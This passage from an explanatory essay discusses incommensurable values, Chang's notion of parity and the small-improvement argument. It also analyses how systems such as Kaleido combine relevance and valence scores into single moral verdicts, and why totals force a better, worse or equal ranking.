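# Incommensurable values, parity and single-number moral scores

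## What it means for values or options to be incommensurable

Incommensurability is a topic in value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and how goods compare. It concerns choices in which the things at stake do not seem measurable on one scale, or in which neither option seems better and yet the two do not seem equal. Philosophers have mostly discussed such choices in human decisions about careers, family duties and public spending, for example. The topic now also matters in engineering, because some computer systems judge an action by listing the values that count for or against it, giving each a number and adding the numbers up. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) introduced Kaleido, a language model that supplies such numbers. This raises the question of whether there is always a right total when a machine adds up numbers for values such as honesty and kindness.

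A friend gives a dull speech at a wedding and asks a guest how it went. The guest can tell a white lie and say it was lovely, or gently say that it ran too long. Kindness supports the lie and honesty opposes it. Whether a consideration supports or opposes an action is its valence, and the number for how much it bears on the action is its relevance score. Suppose a system gives honesty a relevance score of 0.6 and kindness 0.5, then subtracts one from the other. Its verdict, or overall judgment, is against the lie by 0.1.

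People often confuse two doubts about that 0.1. The first is that honesty and kindness may have no common unit, so the weights 0.6 and 0.5 would not be amounts of the same thing. The second is that, in this case, lying may be neither better nor worse than telling the truth, nor equally good, so no total could be right. Someone can have the first doubt and still think it obvious what the guest should do.

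### Values without a common unit

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of the diagonal of a square with side 1. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) traces the idea from there to Aristotle, who suggested that some goods are too different to measure in any single unit, including money. The real numbers, which include both 1 and √2, later solved the mathematical problem, but no similar solution for values is accepted by everyone.

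An ordinal scale ranks things without showing how far apart they are. A cardinal scale also gives the distances in some unit, and the doubt about weights concerns only this kind of scale. Chang uses everyday instruments to explain the two types of cardinal scale. A Fahrenheit thermometer is an interval scale. Differences in degrees are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. A yardstick is a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Two values have no common unit when no cardinal scale measures both. If honesty and kindness have no common unit, honesty is never worth 20 units more than kindness, or three times as much.

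Adding scores for different values requires a common unit. Suppose the honesty and kindness scores each measure their value properly, on separate scales with true zeros. A designer could then double every kindness score without losing information, just as a carpenter can restate a length in half-feet. But in the guest's case, doubling raises the score for the lie from 0.5 to 1.0 while the score against it stays at 0.6, so the verdict flips. The original verdict therefore depended on an exchange rate between the two scales. If honesty and kindness have no common unit, no fact about the values fixes that rate.

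Chang distinguishes two versions of the claim that values are incommensurable: a weak one, on which no single unit measures all values, and a strong one, on which no two values share a unit. The weak version allows that honesty and kindness might share a unit, but it is still a problem for a system that scores dozens of rights, duties and virtues on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Aristotle also hinted that people could deal with the problem by stipulating a currency that serves well enough for practical purposes. A designer can reasonably do the same by treating the weights as a convention. But to find out when the convention has gone wrong, someone has to judge the options without it.

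### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Such judgments are possible because ranking does not need a unit. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject points out that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Her handbook chapter *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives a fuller example, in which no unit measures both the value of buying a new car and the value of giving the money to Oxfam, but giving it to Oxfam may still be the morally better choice. In the same way, the guest might know that the truth is better here without knowing by how much.

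Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The standard illustration comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since a slightly improved legal career would still not clearly be better than the musical one. If a choice is like this, giving each option a single total score must misdescribe it, because of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that humans often identify cases of incommensurability and AI agents never do. "Never" is too strong for a chatbot, which can write that neither option is better, but it is accurate for a system that only compares scores.

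Philosophers disagree about what else might be true of two incommensurable options. The answer depends on the trichotomy, the thesis that if two options are comparable, the first is better than, worse than or equally good as the second. Most philosophers have assumed it. If they are right, incommensurable options are also incomparable, which means that no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, whereas "not better than" only rules out one such relation.

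Chang rejects the trichotomy and thinks that some options are on a par, meaning they are comparable, yet neither better, worse nor equally good. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) explains the idea with a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, which are delicious in quite different ways. The difference in tastiness between them is not zero, unlike the difference between the sorbet and itself, but it favours neither dessert. Equal goodness is a zero difference, betterness is a difference with a size and a direction, and parity is a difference with a size and no direction. Incomparable options have no evaluative difference between them, not even a zero one.

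Chang offers a thought experiment to make a fourth relation, parity, easier to accept. Imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person concludes that they cannot be compared in tastiness, since neither tastes better. This person has overlooked equality. Chang thinks that defenders of the trichotomy, who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal", may have overlooked a relation too. The thought experiment does not prove that parity exists, but it does show that "comparable" should not be defined as "better, worse or equal".

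Writers use these terms differently. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, applying both to options when neither is better and they are not equal in value. Chang uses "incommensurable" for things that lack a common unit and "incomparable" for things between which no positive relation holds. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses both words for options, in the senses defined above, but an earlier version applied "incommensurable" to abstract values and "incomparable" to options. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), accept that Chang's usage fits the word's origin, but use "incommensurable" for every kind of hard comparison because the field has no other umbrella term. So "honesty and kindness are incommensurable" may mean only that the two lack a common unit or, more strongly, that neither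 is better and they are not equal in value.

### Better in what respect

Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, just as a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in something like length or mass. She calls this respect the covering consideration. Even chalk and cheese, the proverbial incomparables, are easy to compare once a covering consideration is specified. For example, cheese is better as a housewarming gift. Two careers may be incommensurable with respect to the sense of purpose they bring, even though one is clearly better for financial security.

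The guest's choice contains several comparisons of this sort. The honest answer is better with respect to truthfulness, and the lie is better with respect to the friend's mood that evening. Difficulty arises only when the options are compared with respect to a covering consideration that includes both values, such as being a good friend or overall moral rightness, and any claim that they are incommensurable has to be about a comparison of that kind. Chang calls two things noncomparable, rather than incomparable, when the respect does not apply to them at all. The number four and the colour blue are noncomparable in tastiness, for example, because neither could have a taste. Such pairs never turn up in real choices.

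Some philosophers think that values also have a ranking in the abstract, such as human life above fine food, with no substantive covering consideration behind it. Chang replies with the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor is not mistaken about the value of life, because the choice is about a whole life, which can include good meals. If Chang is right, the importance of honesty and kindness can shift with what the choice is about, so a fixed weight for one against the other is suspect whether or not they share a unit.

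A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies the distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The post holds that helpfulness and harmfulness have no common unit. It concludes that developers should ask people which of two responses is better for humanity, rather than train separate scorers for the two and trade off the scores. People can judge that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it, without an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmfulness. A commenter answered that developers would love to train on "beneficial for humanity" but do not have access to it. The proposal avoids the need to set weights, but a scorer trained on the overall question still gives each response one number, so it ranks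 every pair, even if some pairs are incomparable.

### A great gain against a trivial loss

The bomb case is easy because the two sides are so uneven. Such uneven cases are common, and they are the best reason to deny that values without a common unit make every pair of options incommensurable. Chang's *Introduction* illustrates this with Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, even though one is a composer and the other a painter. So a difference in kind cannot by itself block comparison, and the difference between music and painting is not enough to make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable in creativity.

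The same goes for honesty and kindness. A doctor who hides a treatable tumour to spare a patient one afternoon of distress does wrong, and we can see this without a common unit for the two values. A nurse who tells a frightened, dying man that his new haircut suits him does nothing terrible. Both cases involve the same values as the wedding speech, but each sets a great deal of one against very little of the other. In Chang's similar example, a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket, whether or not justice and mercy share a common unit.

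This argument does not settle the close cases. People who believe in incommensurability can accept all of it, and some have built it into their accounts. Elizabeth Anderson, whose conditions Andersson and Herlitz list, counts goods as incommensurable only if there is no gross difference in how well each meets its own standard. If a scoring system gives the doctor's lie 0.9 on honesty and 0.1 on kindness, its verdict stays the same until kindness weighs more than nine times as much as honesty. Almost any sensible weights will give the right verdict in a case this lopsided, so getting it right is poor evidence that the weights are correct.

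A strict moralist may hold that honesty always outranks kindness, however small the lie and however great the comfort it gives. Some writers call this relation, also known as trumping, a form of incommensurability. But it leaves no gap in the ranking, because the moralist has a verdict on every white lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets trumping aside because it is compatible with cardinal measurement.

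### Many values do not guarantee a gap

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Its best-known modern defender is the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Drawing on his work, *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, argues that if fundamental values such as honesty and mercy have no common measure, there are no correct weights for them, and no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

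The part about weights follows, but the part about utility functions needs another premise. A utility function, in the minimal sense, assigns numbers to options so that better options get higher numbers. Such numbers exist whenever someone can rank a finite list of options consistently from worst to best, with ties allowed, whatever units the underlying values have or lack. Ruling them out requires showing that some options have no place in the ranking, which raises the doubt about verdicts again. The paper also stresses that no weighting resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. That is true of the wedding guest, who will lose either some honesty or some kindness, but one of those losses could still be worse than the other. Chang reads Berlin's own use of "incommensurable" as a point about this kind of loss, in which justice and mercy cannot both be fully realised.

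Pluralism still makes gaps more likely, and most philosophers' examples set different values against each other. Andersson and Herlitz think this is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies incommensurability. But pluralism does not entail incommensurability, which may also arise even if there is only one supreme value. Someone who thinks that value is pleasure, for instance, may find that pleasure comes in different qualities. Lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news are both pleasant, but it is far from clear that one is just a larger amount of the same thing. Chang takes this thought from John Stuart Mill, though one can doubt whether a philosopher who ranked pleasures by quality really believed in a single value.

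Perhaps the most often cited example comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), which describes a pupil who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The young man's elder brother had died in the offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. His father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived only for her remaining son. Staying would certainly help one person, while going might help a nation or might achieve nothing. Sartre argued that the available moral guides did not settle the choice. Christian doctrine requires a man to love his neighbour but does not specify whether that means his mother or his compatriots. Either choice could break Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, depending on whom one considers. Nor could the pupil decide by the strength of his love for his mother, because only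 staying would prove that he loved her enough to stay. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose."

That remark about feelings applies to any attempt to assign a number to a person's kindness or devotion from their feelings before they have acted. But Sartre thought that no values exist before the choice, so he did not offer the case as one of two values that cannot be ranked. Chang accordingly treats his young man as making a choice to which reasons do not apply at all. Others cite him as a plain case of someone facing incommensurable options. Some of his trouble was also ordinary uncertainty, since he might have spent the war in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in Algiers.

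## How relevance and valence scores become a verdict

The verdict on the wedding guest's lie depended on two invented weights, 0.6 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness. The model Kaleido produces numbers like these for any action a user types in. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2023 and published it at an AI conference in 2024. Later projects have reused the model or its basic design, in which each consideration gets a relevance score and a valence, and a rule combines them.

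### From an action to a list of considerations

Kaleido learned from the output of a larger model, GPT-4. *Value Kaleidoscope* started with 31,000 short descriptions of actions that people had submitted to Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgment. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each action and labelled each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or able to do either. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, contains 218,000 of these considerations. One of its ten largest groups of situations concerns lying to friends to spare their feelings or save the friendship. Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of the dataset, and all three rated the item good 91% of the time.

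The team then trained an open language model with 3 billion parameters on four tasks: naming a consideration that bears on an action, judging whether a given consideration is relevant, judging its valence, and explaining the connection.

Kaleido generates 100 candidate considerations for a new action. It gives each one a relevance score, sorts them from most to least relevant, and discards those below a threshold. It then works down the list and drops any candidate whose wording or meaning is too close to one it has already kept. It gives each remaining candidate a valence, which consists of probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either" that add up to 1. About eight considerations remain on average, but the number depends on the settings, which the team tuned to make the lists resemble GPT-4's. A stricter version keeps five and a looser one keeps eleven.

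### What the relevance score measures

Kaleido's calculation multiplies everything else by the relevance score, so the score acts as a weight, although the team did not train it to be one. In training, the model received an action and a consideration and had to label the consideration relevant or not. The correct label was "relevant" if GPT-4 had listed the consideration for that action, and "not relevant" if the researchers had taken it from another action. The relevance score is the probability that the trained model gives to "relevant", so it estimates how likely GPT-4 was to list the consideration for that action.

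The relevance labels in this training data are only yes or no, with no degrees. One example pairs stealing food for starving children with the duty to respect others' property. Another pairs stepping over a five-year-old to grab chips with the value of convenience. Both are labelled yes, although few people would think convenience matters much in the second case. The borrowed considerations are mostly far off the subject, such as punctuality for someone cooking a dinner that only the cook will enjoy, so the model could do well by telling topics apart. It gave the right answer on 88% of held-out examples.

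The team also collected 18 human judgments on each of about 700 considerations and correlated the relevance score with the share of people who called the consideration relevant. The correlations ran from 0.25 to 0.31 across five model sizes, so the scores account for between 6% and 10% of the variation in those shares. The comparison is a little unfair to Kaleido because pairs of annotators gave the same answer 90% of the time, mostly "relevant", leaving little variation to predict. Still, larger models did not do better. The largest had the lowest correlation, and the team suspected that its more confident scores were overconfident.

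A perfect correlation would not have made relevance a measure of importance either. Everyone might agree that punctuality is relevant to arriving ten minutes late at a friend's party and also that it hardly matters there. *BayesBench* (2026) uses a scale meant to measure importance. A detail of a moral story gets a 5 if removing it would probably change the judgment, and a 2 if it is useful background that would not shift the verdict on its own, such as a couple sharing a one-bedroom apartment. But raters need some idea of the verdict before they can apply this scale. It can describe what a judgment depended on, but it is less help to a system that must derive the judgment from the scores.

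### Adding the scores

Kaleido's authors designed it to model diverse values rather than to make judgments, but they extended it to do so with one formula:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *a* is the action and *v* runs over the considerations that survived the filters. R(v|a) is the relevance of the consideration to the action, and V(v|a) is its valence. Because the valence consists of three probabilities, the sum gives three totals, one each for support, opposition and "either". The largest total determines the verdict.

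The *Value Kaleidoscope* code page shows the scores for biking to work instead of driving:

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
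| Right to a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Duty to promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Multiplying each valence by its relevance and adding up the columns gives 5.37 for support, 0.74 for opposition and 1.81 for "either", so the verdict favours biking. The main attraction of the method is that a user can see where each part of the total came from and can leave out a value by setting its weight to zero. Without convenience, almost nothing opposes biking. The team found that evenly spread totals tend to go with ambiguous or controversial cases.

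The relevance scores barely affect the totals in this example, because the filter has removed the low ones and the eight that remain lie between 0.98 and 1.00. If they were all exactly 1, support would come to 5.42 and opposition to 0.76. The totals are therefore close to a count of the considerations on each side, so duplicates matter a great deal. The environment appears three times, as a duty, a value and a right, and health appears twice. Kaleido does not remove these duplicates because it only compares values with values, rights with rights and duties with duties. With one entry each for the environment and health, support would fall to 2.41.

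Biking wins either way, but double counting could change the verdict in a closer case. ValuePrism contains "truthfulness" as a value, "duty to tell the truth" as a duty and "right to truth" as a right. If all three were listed for the guest's white lie and the friend's feelings were listed once, opposition to the lie would outweigh support by about three to one, even though nobody had decided that honesty was three times as important. Double counting can also give a mistake extra weight. For the action of high-fiving someone because their dog had died, Kaleido listed compassion as both a value and a duty, and labelled both as supporting the high five.

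### How well the totals match human judgments

The team tested the formula on four collections of actions that people had labelled as morally acceptable or not. They did not train Kaleido on these labels. The table shows the percentage of cases the formula got right, next to the scores for always giving the most common label and for Delphi, which was trained on human labels.

| Dataset | Most common label | Kaleido's totals | After recalibration | Delphi |
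|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (online speech) | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (social norms) | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

The results for ETHICS and Moral Stories are good for a model that had not been trained on the task. Every action in those datasets is either acceptable or unacceptable, so the team ignored the "either" total and compared only support with opposition. SBIC and Social Chemistry also have a neutral label, and there the raw totals did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

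The team recalibrated by fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, from Kaleido's totals to the human labels. This raised accuracy on Social Chemistry by almost 15 points. The totals therefore held useful information, but the rule "the largest total wins" put the boundaries between verdicts in the wrong places for that dataset. The team needed human verdicts to find better boundaries, although the scores were supposed to supply the verdicts. A designer who applies the formula to new kinds of actions without human labels can't make this correction.

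### The white lie, worked through

*Value Kaleidoscope* illustrates its tasks with the example of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula treats a close case.

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The support total is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.855. The opposition total is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.855. The two sides tie, and "either" gets only 0.09.

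If the relevance of the friend's well-being is 0.92 instead of 0.90, support becomes 0.045 + 0.828 = 0.873 and opposition becomes 0.81 + 0.046 = 0.856, so the verdict is that the guest should lie. The lead of support over opposition is 0.85 times the difference between the two relevance scores, so the tie holds only if those scores are equal. The verdict changed because of a slightly higher estimate of the chance that GPT-4 would have listed the friend's well-being, and it is hard to see why that should make lying right.

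The "either" total does not reflect the conflict between honesty and friendship. It measures the model's uncertainty about the direction of each consideration separately, and here both directions are clear, because honesty opposes the lie and friendship supports it. The total therefore stays near zero however evenly balanced the two are.

Some designs compress the scores further. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to pick the response closest to a given user's values. One method turns Kaleido's valence into a single number by counting support as 1, "either" as 0.5 and opposition as 0. A consideration with a 50% chance of supporting and a 50% chance of opposing therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that certainly depends on context. The paper's test labels have the same feature. Three people marked whether a chatbot's answer agreed with a moral rule, and the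 researchers added the marks so that agreement and disagreement would cancel out. An answer that split the annotators could therefore get the same middle label as one that all three marked neutral. The Kaleido method did only marginally better than choosing at random, perhaps partly because half the test concerned qualities such as verbosity, which are far from what Kaleido was trained on.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) asks a language model how likely the public is to see a behaviour as moral or immoral with respect to justice, virtue, deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism and common sense, and then overall. Each answer is a pair of percentages that must add up to 100. An act that is very just to one person and very unjust to another could score 50–50 on justice, and so could an act that has nothing to do with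 justice.

### Why totals force trichotomy

Any system that compares options by single totals has trichotomy built in. Suppose a rule T gives every option one real number. The system treats option *x* as better than option *y* when T(x) > T(y), as worse when T(x) < T(y), and as equally good when T(x) = T(y). Exactly one of these holds for any two real numbers, so the system never returns any other verdict.

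The proof holds wherever the numbers come from, so a larger model, better training data or more decimal places would not change the conclusion. It also applies when Kaleido compares total support with total opposition for a single action, because those totals are real numbers too. Listing the totals without comparing them would avoid the result but give no verdict.

This does not show that the verdicts are wrong. Someone who accepts the trichotomy will think that a system of totals has the right structure and that only its numbers could be wrong.

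Such a system leaves out the difference between conflict and indifference, which Flanigan and Si (2026) describe in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They model a person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking, and keep the evidence from each priority separate. A person who must choose whether a trolley spares their mother or 1,000 strangers may have strong priorities on both sides, while a person choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no reason to care. A standard model that reduces all the evidence to one difference in score cannot distinguish these cases, because evenly matched strong reasons and an absence of reasons both give a difference of zero. Flanigan and Si say that adding values linearly "automatically resolves trade-offs" and so hides the conflict.

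### When a ranking can have numbers

The converse is also true, and it is the best defence of single numbers. If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, numbers can always represent it. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever one option matches or beats a second and the second matches or beats a third, the first also matches or beats the third.

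Each option can be scored by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose the guest thinks a gentle truth is best, the lie and a change of subject are equally good, and a blunt truth is worst. The gentle truth scores 4, the lie and the change of subject score 3 each, and the blunt truth scores 1.

This always works. Suppose *x* is better than *y*. By transitivity, *x* is at least as good as everything that *y* is at least as good as. It is also at least as good as itself, which *y* is not, so *x* has the higher score. If *x* and *y* are equally good, they are at least as good as exactly the same options and get the same score. (With infinitely many options the theorem needs a further condition. A moralist for whom any gain in honesty outranks any gain in kindness has a complete ranking, but if both values vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers fits it.)

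Economists routinely use such numbers. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* gives the example of a shopper who chooses 3 apples and 4 oranges over 5 apples and 2 oranges at the same cost. The numbers representing such choices need not measure any inner sensation. A designer who could rank every option would therefore lose nothing by expressing the ranking as numbers.

### Why a weighted sum needs more than a ranking

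The guest's scores of 4, 3, 3 and 1 are only ordinal, so 100, 3, 3 and −7 would give the same ranking. The scores don't show how much of each came from honesty and how much from kindness. A weighted sum is supposed to show this, so it needs an exchange rate between the two.

Even a complete ranking may not match any sum of separate scores. A sales pitch can be honest or dishonest, and warm or cold. A customer might reasonably rank the warm honest pitch first, then the cold honest one, then the cold dishonest one, and the warm dishonest one last, because warmth makes an honest seller more pleasant and a dishonest one more dangerous. This ranking is complete and transitive, so each pitch as a whole can be given a number that preserves the order. But those numbers can't be the sum of a score for honesty and a score for warmth, because warmth would have to score higher than coldness to rank the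 honest pitches correctly and lower to rank the dishonest ones correctly.

Kaleido avoids this contradiction because it scores every consideration separately for each action. In one of the paper's examples, health is usually irrelevant to whether Leticia kisses Marco, but it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss when Marco is sick. This flexibility is a strength and fits Chang's view that a value's importance shifts with the choice. But it also means that the exchange rate between two values can change from one action to the next, and nothing in the model's training specified what the rate should be.

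In other systems, designers set the exchange rate between values by hand. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes the planning software of self-driving cars, which adds up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use and picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers choose the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk. One candidate rule for allocating donated livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much extra distance is justified to reach a sicker patient. Tests of moral reasoning can also require weights, though not always numeric ones. The rubric in *MoReBench* (2025) gives a language model's response credit for assigning weights, importance or priority rules to its considerations and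 for explaining them. A priority rule such as "never deceive a patient about a diagnosis" doesn't require an exchange rate.

Another approach is to infer weights from decisions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two reasonable recommendations each. They tagged every recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) each of four principles: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Their benchmark is also called ValuePrism, but it is unrelated to Kaleido's dataset. For each doctor or language model, they then found the weight for each principle that made the weighted sum of the tags best predict the choices. If a doctor keeps choosing what the patient wants over what would help the patient most, the fitted weight for autonomy goes up. Assuming a weighted sum is a fair description,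 the weights describe how a decision-maker trades off the principles, but not how anyone ought to.

In a study of ten frontier models, adding up the ratings of a person's acts approximated the models' judgment of that person fairly well, with a consistent error where one act was extreme. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had the models repeatedly choose the morally better of two people, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. They first rated 229 single acts, and then 160 people who had each done two of them. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the people's ratings. But in all ten models, someone with one extraordinary virtue and a minor wrong outranked someone with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the sums were nearly equal.

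### Two kinds of false precision

False precision is a numeric difference finer than the measurement, or the values measured, can support. Kaleido's sample output puts the probability that health supports doing a pushup at 0.99961, and the probability that health opposes it at 0.0000060631. The computer calculated those digits and the result is reproducible, but they may not correspond to anything, either because the measurement is too coarse or because the values themselves are not that precise.

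One is measurement noise, where a right answer exists but the instrument is too crude to find it to that many digits. If Kaleido's relevance scores were off by 0.05, the 0.02 margin that decided the white lie could be noise. More data or a better instrument reduces this kind of error.

In Chandak and colleagues' study, eight other physicians retagged the same 50 cases, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. Most of the disagreements were about whether a principle was involved at all, and only 17% were about which way it pointed. For 14 of the 25 doctors on the panel, 50 decisions were not enough to show that the four fitted weights differed from each other. If such a doctor's profile put autonomy slightly above justice, the difference could be due to chance.

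Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, used a pair of numbers much like Kaleido's to score answers to 1,440 questions about conflicting values. GPT-4o rated how closely an answer complied with a value, from 1 to 6, and how far it endorsed the value, from −2 to +2. Correlations among GPT-4o, a second model and three human raters fell between 0.74 and 0.80, and GPT-4o agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. This is much better than Kaleido's 0.25 to 0.31, but recognizing that an answer defends security is easier than deciding how much security matters.

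The other kind of false precision arises when there is no fact for the digits to match. Nobody can give the area of a fog bank to the square centimetre, even with a better camera, because the fog has no edge that sharp. Weights for values may be like this. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a case in which all the experts in ethics agree, with full certainty, about which values matter and how to combine them. They could still agree that no single set of precise weights is correct, and that it would be wrong to insist on weighting efficiency and fairness at exactly 50:50. Similarly, the framework behind the four principles of medical ethics deliberately leaves them unranked. If this is right, there is no true weight for the third digit of a relevance score to estimate. One response is to use several acceptable sets of weights instead of one.

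The two kinds are easy to confuse because they look the same on the screen, but they call for different responses. A team that suspects noise should collect more judgments. If no fact exists at that level of detail, more judgments will produce a stable average with a small margin of error, and the average will look more trustworthy than it is.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed profile of this sort in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They gathered 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from other users. They used Kaleido to extract the values in the users' explanations and grouped them into 60 categories, from aesthetics to well-being. In the prompt, they tell a language model that it has a moral profile, which scores the importance of each category from 0 (no relevance) to 1 (utmost importance). The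 model must call the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable based only on this profile. No formula adds up the scores, so how the model combines them is unknown.

The researchers drew the profiles at random, in proportion to how often people had mentioned each value in dilemmas on the same topic. In the paper's example, a profile keeps only the three most prominent values and scales their scores to add up to 1. Each dilemma got as many profiles as it had human judgments, and the team compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. The best method without profiles, a panel of several models, differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average. With profiles, the gap fell to 8 points, and on the dilemmas that divided people most it fell from 31 to 5. The models' explanations also drew on a wider range of values. The ten values they mentioned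 most fell from 82% of all mentions to 51%, compared with 35% for people's top ten.

This is good evidence that numeric profiles can make a model's verdicts vary roughly as people's do, but not that any one score is right. The scores come from how often people mention a value, and someone can mention convenience in passing and still care far more about honesty. The experiment also compared using a whole profile with using none, so it doesn't show whether a model responds sensibly to the difference between 0.31 and 0.33. The improvement came from running many profiles and looking at the spread of verdicts, but a user who asks once gets only one verdict from one profile.

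## Arguments that some options are neither better, worse nor equal

Comparing totals can only rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. This is harmless if completeness is true, meaning that one of those three relations always holds. The best-known argument against completeness starts with two options that seem evenly matched. If a slight improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other, the two were not equal in the first place.

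### The small-improvement argument

Suppose, in Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, that neither career is better and that the law firm then raises its offer a little. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, adds $1,000 in a similar example that sets law against philosophy. With Raz's careers, the argument runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
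2. The higher-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The higher-paid legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. So the original legal career and the musical career are not equally good.
5. So the legal career is neither better than, worse than nor equally good as the musical career.

Step 4 follows from premises 2 and 3. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The higher-paid legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts premise 3.

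All the comparisons must concern the same covering consideration, here goodness as a career. *Hard Choices* warns that some versions of the argument improve an option with a dollar or a beach holiday that may be irrelevant to the original comparison. Similarly, the extra $1,000 might make the job better only as a legal career. Chang replies that the argument works just as well for two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law.

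The improvement doesn't have to be tiny. If $1,000 seems too little to notice, the firm can offer $5,000, as long as the new offer is still not better than the musical career. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions with very large improvements.

Raz treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurability. In a passage that Andersson and Herlitz quote, he calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and there is, or could be, another option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. The test applies even if the firm never raises its offer, because the third option only has to be possible.

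The idea is older than Raz's 1986 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce presented a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage wanted a way to tell indifference from preference and drew no conclusion about incomparability. Ronald de Sousa did draw one in 1974, using the example of a woman who has no preference between $1,000 and her virtue. She would rather have $1,500 than $1,000, yet she has no preference between $1,500 and her virtue either. Ten years later the moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist.

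Chang also gives a more abstract version for those who distrust judgments about particular careers or writers. It needs only one general claim, that a single dollar of salary cannot take a career from being worse than a very different career to being better than it. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the musical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. Since no single dollar can take it from worse to better, at some salary it must be neither. It cannot be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, which contradicts the general claim.

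This reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Chang replies that her claim about the dollar doesn't lead to a similar absurdity, because it allows that many dollars could make the legal career better. She grants that the argument might still appeal to people partly because the word "better" is vague.

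### What the step about equality assumes

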